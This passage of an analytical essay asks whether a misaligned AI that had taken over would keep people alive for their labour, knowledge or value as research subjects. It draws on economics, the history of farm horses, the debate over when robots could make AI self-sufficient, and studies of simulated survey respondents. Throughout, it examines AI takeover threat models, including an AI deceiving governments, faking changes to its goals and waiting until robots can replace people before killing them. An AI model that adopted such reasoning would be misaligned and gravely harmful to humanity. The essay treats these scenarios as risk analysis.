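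Better technology can more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years after AI can do all jobs. He doesn't expect that to last, because invention has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As progress slows, the shortage of land and energy would push wages down again. In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers starve and the resulting shortage of labour raises wages. In an economy with AI they can, because AIs can go on working for less than a person needs to survive. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

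As Barnett points out, comparative advantage is compatible with all of this. It guarantees that hiring a person would make sense for some task, but it sets no lower limit on the pay.

Workers fare better in some models. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse as an economy approaches full automation, but that society could prevent this by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. An AI that had taken over would have no reason to follow such a rule. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead allows physical work to need much more compute than mental work. People can then keep essential physical jobs for a long time, and permanently if the supply of compute hits a limit. This is probably the best case for labour in these models, though it depends on how long an AI would go without capable robots, which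 is discussed in the next section.

The upper limit on wages is falling quickly for work that AI can already do. A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so it is weak evidence about the price of robots that could do physical work such as plumbing.

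### Horses, cows and bees

Something similar has already happened to horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer who owns both and has three acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

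American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.5 million in 1900, according to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the US agricultural census that also counts donkeys. The number grew while railways were spreading, so anyone who had predicted that steam would put horses out of work would have seemed wrong. Trains took over long journeys but created new work for horses carrying goods to and from the stations. Much of the increase came from farmers settling the Midwest and the West.

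The census counted 25.2 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920, 13.9 million in 1940 and 2.9 million in 1959, a fall of 88 percent. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports from census figures. Early tractors were huge and could not work between rows of growing crops, and as late as 1940 most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. New machines had made horses more useful for a century, but that trend did not predict what happened once a machine could do nearly all of their work.

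Horses also became cheaper to feed. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Cheaper hay did not save them, possibly because stables, vets and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper in the same way. The essay's author admits in the comments that this weakens the comparison, since AI might make nearly everything people need cheaper.

The comparison also doesn't show that replacement means killing. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, but federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 19,000 (6 percent). The share rose later but stayed below half. The population shrank largely because farmers didn't replace the animals that died. Many kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them. An AI indifferent to people would not have that fondness, but it might still let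 the human population dwindle if killing people took more resources than waiting.

Fondness probably explains much of the later recovery too. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* quotes a census count of 3.7 million horses and similar animals on American farms in 2002, up 19.3 percent in five years. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the number of horses people keep still depends on the state of technology, because people might keep fewer real horses if they could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

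Tabarrok thinks people would do better than horses for three reasons. First, he argues that engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some jobs than at others, which leaves more room for specialisation. Second, people can use new technology, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. Third, people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make.

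A takeover removes the last of these, because people would no longer control the income. Uneven skills raise the gains from trade, but the example with parts and repairs shows that the gains can still be smaller than the resources people use. The point about tools is the strongest. A person whose tools let them do 60 repairs an hour would be worth more than the half AI unit that could replace them. But the AI would also have to make those tools, and it could equip a robot instead. In a toy model in the horse essay, people stay employed at a living wage if the technology that helps them improves fast enough compared with the technology that replaces them. If the technology that helps them improves by 1 or 2 percent a year and full automation by more than 10 percent, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

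Cows seem to support the hopeful side, because people are much more powerful than cows and keep a great many of them. Soares answered that nobody yet knows how to make something better from a cow's parts. Cattle also face less competition for their food, since they can live on grass and on land too dry or steep for crops. But an AI that could cover that land with solar panels would have a use for it. Few people would want to be useful in the way cattle are, because that usefulness has preserved the species without doing much for individual cows. Farmers decide how many cattle to breed and when they die, and the useful product of beef cattle is the body itself.

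Bees better support the hope that usefulness will be enough. Farmers need them to pollinate crops, and no machine does this nearly as cheaply. Bees also feed themselves on nectar and pollen that farmers have little other use for. Under the decision rule, people have good reason to leave bees alone or even protect them, because the substitute is poor and the resources are barely contested. Human labour would be in the same position if it suited some job as closely as bees suit flowers, and if the AI had little other use for what people consume. But people did not evolve alongside any task that an AI needs done, as bees did with flowers over millions of years.

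Bees are still hard to replace, which is evidence that evolved things can outperform engineered ones for a long time. But this evidence is about human engineers, who cannot yet build an insect-sized flying robot that refuels from flowers and copies itself. Whether a superintelligence could build one is part of the dispute.

Bees also show that a use can appear late. When humans first hunted, nobody could have guessed that people would one day truck beehives to orchards, and an AI might likewise find a use for people that nobody has thought of. That possibility belongs in L, but it would protect only as many people as the AI thought it might need.

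Most species are neither useful to people nor in much danger from them. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish if they made it a priority, but converting the resources jellyfish use would take a lot of effort and gain people little, so jellyfish survive without being useful. People have also destroyed many forest species that they had nothing against, because they wanted the land.

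### Do people add anything to a better machine?

An AI might still want human help if people noticed things it missed. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It uses chess and medical diagnosis to argue that people don't add enough, but it names no studies of either. Many experiments have examined the general question of how much people add to an AI's work.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams tended to do better than either member alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed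 no clear overall effect.

Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same analysis for experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average team ahead of about 70 percent of people working alone. But in the 171 results where experimenters also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with g = −0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

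The results don't show that teams are getting worse, because the margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the 2024 figure. But they suggest that much more capable AI has not made teamwork beneficial on average. The comparison with AI alone rests on only 54 experiments, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers made small checks.

The teams may lose because people misjudge when to rely on the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. In another experiment, recruiters who had a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Other research has found people discounting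 correct advice from an AI.

In these cases, the person made mistakes in using the AI's advice. A team can therefore lose to an AI even when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. After a takeover the roles would be reversed, and a superintelligence could ask a person for an opinion and ignore it whenever it didn't help, so free advice should never make its decisions worse. The supplement's examples therefore prove less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

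A more relevant experiment would let the AI make the final decision and measure how much better it did with a person to consult. The closest result in the 2026 analysis is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as comparative advantage would predict. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But in all these experiments the person's help took only their time, and an AI deciding whether to keep people would have to count the land and energy that they use. The experiments also tested AIs that people can still sometimes beat. A superintelligence would be much better than people at almost every task, and human contributions have tended to be least valuable when the AI is far ahead.

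### Would lawful trade cost less than conflict?

So far we have assumed that the AI is free to convert people's resources whenever it would benefit. Laws exist partly to prevent this. A rich neighbour might make better use of someone's house, but in a working legal system the neighbour has to buy it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose extending this system to AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry that people and AIs could each have reason to strike first, because people can switch an AI off and the AI can't rely on any promise that they won't. To prevent this, they propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI that could earn and keep things would have something to lose by attacking, and small, repeated deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

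Barnett similarly argues that an AI that wanted paperclips and had roughly human abilities would do badly by stealing, since it might be switched off and make no more paperclips. If the law let it own a factory, it could get what it wanted openly. He also argues that conflict is usually wasteful, so two sides with quite different goals should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war.

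How good that settlement would be for people depends on how much the AI would lose by going to war. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to the AI, and taking them by force would use up 20. The AI would gain 80 by fighting, so it would accept any deal that left it with more than 80, and people could keep up to 20. If force used up only 1, people could keep no more than 1. This loss is the conversion cost K, which would probably be close to zero after a takeover. People might live well on 1 percent of an enormous future economy, but the AI would have to decide what to do about them while the economy was still small, and they could not all live on 1 percent of what they use today.

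The deal would also have to last. An AI that is growing stronger can keep to it this year and find next year that using force has become easier. People could guard against this only if they kept some way of punishing the AI for breaking the deal.

Both proposals therefore depend on a rough balance of power, which a takeover ends by definition. Human courts might still operate, but nobody could make the AI obey them, and people's rights would last only as long as the AI had its own reasons to respect them. The proposals could still help prevent a takeover, which is what Salib and Goldstein designed theirs to do. If they succeeded, the substitution objection might never apply.

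Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence but expect most people to be much better off, because they could live on other income, such as returns from investments. After a takeover, though, the AI would decide what those investments were worth.

If there were many AIs, they would need rules for dealing with each other, so some kind of law might survive. Barnett suggests that these rules could also protect people. Any AI can expect that more capable ones will eventually overtake it, so it has a selfish reason to support a norm against harming the weak. This could hold even when nobody needs human labour. But the AIs might limit the norm to AIs, much as workers who expect to grow old have supported pensions for elderly people but not for horses.

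## How long would an AI depend on people before it had replacements?

The substitution objection rests on a comparison between people and machines that mostly do not exist yet. An AI that took over tomorrow would need human miners, electricians and chip engineers to keep running, even if future robots could do their work much better.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI as a population of AIs with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Her definition requires machines as well as intelligence. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station on Earth, but if people were still doing that work, it could lose power soon after they died because it would have no robots to take over.

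To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power stations, chips and buildings. To grow, they could at first rewrite their software to fit more copies on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them, and build data centres and power stations for the new chips. Cotra adds that they would have to find new materials as old sources ran out and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

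AIs that killed everyone before they could do all this would also destroy themselves. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over, and stay in control, while people still did essential physical work. People's labour would then protect them until the AIs became self-sufficient. If the robots were already in place at the takeover, people's labour would give them no protection.

Being able to survive without people is also different from being better off without them. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of an industry. At *adequacy*, machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output, because they contribute less than it takes to feed and deal with them. Farming hasn't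 reached even adequacy, since a combine harvester can't harvest anything without people.

If an AI's industry had only just reached adequacy, the AI could survive after killing everyone but might lose most of its output, so it would have a reason to wait. Supremacy is roughly the point where S exceeds H in the decision rule. Cotra expects the later stages to come quickly, because AIs that had taken over AI research would learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need.

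### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give very different dates for self-sufficient AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

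Lee's estimate comes largely from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where delivery robots from a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels, brought people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't name any breakthrough they lacked. He expects humanoid robots to spread even more slowly. Once someone builds one with all the abilities of a human body, he thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

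Lee and Cotra disagree first about what holds today's robots back. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough, especially their hands, which lack the sense of touch that lets a person pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, takes a similar view. Gulf Today's *Tech gurus say human like robots are next big thing* (2025) quotes him calling it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids with human-like abilities within decades. Cotra suspects the robots' brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars.

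The history of remote control supports Cotra on this point. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a great deal of skilled work when they are well controlled. But a self-sufficient AI would need them to do all of that work, and they may not be able to.

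Lee's second worry is repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch.

Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to replace skilled workers, who have a lot of *tacit knowledge*, things they know how to do but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge,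 since automating chip production would be profitable. If they haven't, she thinks AIs may be able to work it out from textbooks and trial and error.

Tacit knowledge gives an AI a good reason not to kill chip engineers suddenly, but a much weaker reason to keep them for ever. An AI that controlled the factories could first watch the engineers work and ask them questions, then use what it learned to train their replacements, so it wouldn't have to reconstruct their knowledge later. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a company already doing something like this. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they work and sometimes offers to cover their whole salary.

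AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. As in Yudkowsky's example of the mixed vials, this would need people at the start, but perhaps only a few laboratory workers. Lee accepts that clever enough AIs would probably find a technology like this, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence for this part of their forecast, which is probably the hardest to check.

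### What can the robots of 2026 do?

Production of humanoid robots is rising very fast from a low base. Wang reports figures from the research firm Interact Analysis that put it at fewer than 2,000 in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped more than twice as many in those six months, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

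Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects when its rival AgiBot counts wheeled machines with human-like torsos as humanoids.

Few of these robots do the work that an AI would need. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000 shipments in the half-year, according to El Diario Web. Entertainment accounted for 33.6 percent of them, research and data collection for 27 percent, manufacturing for 12.8 percent and logistics for 4.9 percent. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 3,900 robots worldwide. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, but "commercial" could include robots that entertain visitors at trade fairs.

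Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, or growth of about 70 percent a year. If that rate continued and no robot wore out, the world would have about 3.4 million humanoids by the end of 2032, 100 million during 2039 and a billion during 2043. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. On this trend, there would be enough robots within Cotra's ten years by her estimate, but not by Lee's. This projection extends a trend that has barely started many years into the future, and it doesn't account for whether the robots could do the work.

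Robots get their best quality results on narrow tasks. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) describes a humanoid that supplies nuts on a Xiaomi car production line. In a three-hour trial in March, it succeeded 90.2 percent of the time. Four months later Xiaomi claimed 98 percent, against about 99 percent for people. At one cycle every 76 seconds, this would mean nearly eight failures in an eight-hour shift for the robot and fewer than four for a person. But Xiaomi hasn't published the figures that matter most for self-sufficiency, which are how often people had to step in and how often the robot needed servicing.

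Robots do much worse with varied tasks. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (Lee, Understanding AI, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence tried 15 household tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Its robot managed ten of them within three and a half months, much faster than the roboticist who set them had expected. However, it succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. It also had to practise each task separately, with 176 successful examples just for turning a sock inside out. Robots that need a person to teach them every new task can't maintain a power grid on their own.

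Some of the cost of deploying robots today would disappear in an economy without people. Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, quotes a McKinsey partner's estimate that only $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots goes on the machine, while the other $80 pays for safety systems that protect people from it. An AI with no human workers near its robots could save most of that $80, so present costs probably make robots look less competitive than they would be after a takeover.

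### When robots build robots

A billion robots would not make an AI self-sufficient if people still had to build the next billion. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoids as a population and separate growth that depends on human factories from growth that the robots produce themselves. The second kind can sustain itself only if this number is greater than 1:

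P = (r/δ)·e^(Ka)

Here r is the number of new robots that each robot makes a year, and δ is the share of robots that wear out each year. The last factor lets each robot's productivity change with the size of the robot population, a, and K sets how strong this effect is. While the population is small, this factor is close to 1, so the ratio of r to δ is what matters.

If robots last five years on average, δ is 0.2 and each robot has to make more than one new robot every five years. If they last a week, each has to make more than one a week. A fragile robot could fail this test even if robots were quick to build, so Lee is right to treat repair as a separate problem from production. Robots that passed the test would still depend on people if human miners supplied the metal. Zaccone and colleagues have no data from which to estimate r, and their dates for when robots would outnumber people vary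 widely with the assumptions.

Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the supply of workers no longer limited growth, industry could reinvest nearly everything it made, and he finds that output could double about every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, output would still double in well under two years.

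The start would be slower, because the robots and the factories that make them don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and that yearly robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. He thinks more people might work in factories during this period. So even in a very fast transition, human labour could become more valuable for a few years before it lost its value.

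These figures start from the day an AI can do all the mental work that people do, and Binder assumes that such an AI could also operate robots well. They support Cotra's view that AI could become self-sufficient soon after its mental abilities are good enough, but they don't show when that will be or whether Lee is right about hands.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers even faster growth. It argues that the number of robots could double within months if owners reinvested the income from them, and points out that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Duckweed shows that physics allows fast self-copying, but it only has to make more duckweed from water, light and dissolved nutrients, while an AI's machines would also have to make chips.

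At the slow end, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives an example in which computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap depends on the assumptions that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power and that computing power grows by only about 20 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year, the same formula would give about 3 years and 27 years. The example gives good reason to expect computers to take over physical work after mental work, but it doesn't reliably show how long after.

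### How many people would it still need?

An AI would need fewer than eight billion people even before robots could replace all of them. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full replacement, an AI economy that needs perhaps a thousand humans to do unskilled work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. She later said she imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with thousands of people filling the gaps.

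Lee agreed that AI could run a society with people doing the physical work a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thought this would take far more than thousands of people, because the work is spread across so many places. He suggested tens of millions, though he wasn't sure of the number. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1 percent, and the same goes for every telephone pole and crawl space.

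Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. If robots took over 99 percent of that work and the remainder could be shared out perfectly, hundreds of thousands of people could do the remainder. Lee's point about geography implies a higher number, because people can't be in two places at once. An AI could lower the number by closing remote sites or redesigning machines so that robots could service them. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain in enough detail to settle this, so Cotra wants someone to map it and track the number over time.

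Even 50 million workers would be less than 1 percent of humanity. They would need others to grow their food and treat their illnesses, unless machines did that too. An AI that expected to need people for ten years could manage with adults who were already trained. One that expected to need them for fifty years would have to let people raise and educate children, so under Lee's forecast the AI's dependence would protect more people, and for longer.

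### Could people bargain while they were still needed?

The "race" ending of the scenario AI 2027 shows how such a period might go. The US government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly, not knowing that the AI is deceiving it. People want robots anyway, so the AI doesn't have to force anyone to build them. In a passage quoted by Cityview (2025), a few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, while everyone else pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income.

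In the scenario, the AI releases biological weapons once there are enough robots. Cityview quotes its account of what follows in mid-2030: most people die within hours, drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that any of this will happen, but it illustrates how an AI's need for some people could protect everyone for a while. The AI could hardly kill the rest without alarming the people it still needed.

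An AI that depended on people would also have a reason to stop depending on them, because workers can strike, sabotage machines, fall ill or side with a rival. It might therefore pay to replace them even while they were cheaper than robots, just as a country may pay extra to avoid relying on a hostile neighbour for gas. It would gain even more from replacing them if they used their importance to threaten it.

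People could try to use the time to secure lasting terms, for example by refusing to build robots until the AI promised to leave them enough land to live on. But once the robots were built, people would have no way to enforce the promise. Binder describes a similar danger within countries. Governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and full automation could leave every state able to ignore its people, as some states that live on oil can.

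An agreement can outlast the dependence that produced it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norwegians run Norway, live under its laws and mostly believe in them. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep its word. People would do better to demand something the AI couldn't take back later, such as a change to its goals that made it honour agreements. They would have to check that it had made the change, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, and the AI would have a strong reason to fake it.

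Workers would also have to act together. A general strike could stop an AI that needed tens of millions of workers, but an AI that needed only a few thousand might find enough people willing to work in return for their own safety. Cotra warns that a small number of defectors or coerced workers could then be enough to support a takeover. Every new robot would weaken the workers' position, so they would have to bargain early. In a takeover like the one in AI 2027, they would have to do so before they knew they had a reason to.

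## Could records and simulations replace living people as a source of knowledge?

Even an AI that no longer needed human labour might keep people for what it could learn from them. People already know a great deal, from how to graft a fruit tree to what happened in their village fifty years ago. If they went on living, they would also make new discoveries and suggestions. Even people who know nothing useful are evidence about how intelligent species arise and behave.

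Each of these would need a different substitute. A good enough record could preserve existing knowledge, other minds could produce new ideas, and scans and simulations might provide the evidence. On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes all three in reply to the suggestion that an AI should let people go on gathering life experience. His alternative is to take all human brains apart, archive the information in them, and then simulate a much larger variety of agents in a much larger variety of circumstances.

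### Copying what people know

Existing knowledge is the easiest of the three to replace, because a copy can be as useful as the original. A basic record of everyone would take little space. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Interviews of that length with all eight billion people would come to about 52 trillion words, which would fit as plain text on a dozen or so large hard drives.

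A two-hour interview captures only a small part of what a person knows, and it misses tacit knowledge. To record tacit knowledge, the AI would have to watch people at work, as with the chip engineers, and that could take years.

### Would an AI run out of ideas without people?

Nobody can copy a discovery before it is made. The case for needing people here starts from the fact that today's AI learns mostly from human writing, and might get worse if it had only other AIs' writing to learn from. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then training each new model on text generated by the one before. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

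The experiment mostly replaced the human text at each step. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in the mix, the models declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why this matters in the same year, using a simple statistical model. If each generation learns only from the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large. If each generation learns from all the earlier data, including the original human data, the error after n generations is proportional to

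1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This never exceeds about 1.65 for any number of generations. The risk of model collapse therefore justifies keeping an archive of human writing, but it is a poor reason to keep people alive.

An AI can also learn from sources other than text. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on games between human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it at Go.

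Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could always find out whether an idea had worked. Software and mathematics are similar, because a computer can run a program or check a proof. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues built a system that sets its own programming problems and learns from its attempts to solve them, though it started from a model trained on human text. Most of science is slower because it requires experiments, but an AI with its own laboratories could do them without people. An AI that wants paperclips also has little need for tasks in which human approval is the only test of success.

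People might still think of something the AI would miss, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get more varied ideas from minds it designed than from people. Today's AIs are not very good at producing varied ideas, as the survey evidence below shows.

### A clue about aliens

The best case for people as a source of knowledge is that they are evidence of how AI originated. When Sotala asked in 2012 for arguments that AIs would need humans, one commenter replied that a broad range of superintelligences would study their own origins to help predict what aliens they might meet. Aliens could threaten almost any goal, so the commenter thought even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would study its origins. Someone objected that a single generation of people should provide more than enough data. The commenter thought billions of years was a better estimate, because humans were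 such a deep clue.

Another participant answered that even if people were an inexhaustible subject, studying them would have to be a better use of resources, at the margin, than anything else the AI could think of. The AI could study itself and other AIs, which would exist anyway and could be far more varied than humans. It could also create new organisms to experiment on, or examine other animals. If it did want humans, it could raise or simulate a few. And since AIs had replaced humans on Earth, any aliens it met might well be AIs too.

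The first commenter replied that history is irreplaceable once lost. This is true, but it is mostly a reason to keep records. Much of what an AI would want to know about the origin of intelligent life has already happened and left traces in DNA, fossils, ruins and libraries. After a takeover, people would also no longer show how a species develops on its own, because they would be living under a superintelligence.

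Living people could also show how evolved minds react to a much more powerful one. An AI expecting to meet less advanced aliens might find that worth knowing, and it couldn't learn it from history. But it could probably learn this from a small number of people.

### What would a curious AI do with people?

Elon Musk has based a safety plan on a related argument. When he launched xAI, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Such an AI would value knowledge for its own sake but people only as a means of getting it, so the substitution objection still applies.

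Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might develop. In terms of the decision rule, he was claiming that S − H is small and L is large. Patel asked why the AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever it could turn people into. Musk had compared humans with rocks and identical robots, which favors humans, but the AI could use the same resources to make a million different kinds of mind.

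The blogger Scott Alexander had already replied to Musk's first version in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it could use simulated people like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than preferences about traffic. Eventually it would learn enough and move on.

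In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a truth-seeking AI. They also doubt that anyone could make an AI curious in the intended way. Alexander shares this doubt and suggests that an AI that sought complexity in the mathematical sense might prefer random noise to people.

One part of Musk's argument still holds after these replies. A simulation might show many things humanity could do, but if small accidents can change the course of history, an AI that wanted to know what humanity actually does would need the real people, and probably a great many of them. This applies only to an AI that is curious about these particular people. An AI looking for general truths about intelligent life would have no reason to prefer the real history to a simulated one.

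### How closely can AI imitate people now?

The substitution argument depends on simulations of people that are accurate enough to learn from. Companies and social scientists want these too, because surveys are slow and expensive, so evidence about the simulations' accuracy is growing.

Park and colleagues gave a language model information about each participant and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed the answers they were testing from the model's information. They published the first version in 2024 and have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

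| How the answers were predicted | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| A fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based only on someone's demographic details did hardly better than choosing the most popular answer. The interview helped a lot, and most of the benefit came from a small part of it. The best simulations matched people's answers about 92 percent as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The first version of the study reported 85 percent, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was also relative to people's own consistency. It also points out that the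 study tested questionnaires and set tasks, not how people behave over the years.

The simulations did worse on games played for real money, in which participants chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that everyone made the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players were too rational, and interviews didn't fix this. An interview records what people say about themselves, which can differ from what they do with money at stake. After collecting the data, Park and two of his colleagues founded a company that develops such simulations.

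Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, got much worse results when it used Claude Opus 4.6 to create AI "twins" of people who had answered three of its surveys in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Pew left out some of the people in the largest survey because the model was expensive to run. The twins gave President Trump a 46 percent approval rating in both January and April, while the real figure fell from 37 to 34 percent (Pew Research Center, *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, 2026). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

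The twins also agreed with each other more than real people do. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) shows that all of them said China's influence in the world had been growing, compared with 62 percent of real people, and 98 percent thought China gained more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42 percent. This is a problem for the proposal to simulate a larger variety of agents than humanity provides, because current models tend to produce a smaller variety, even when they are told to be thousands of different people.

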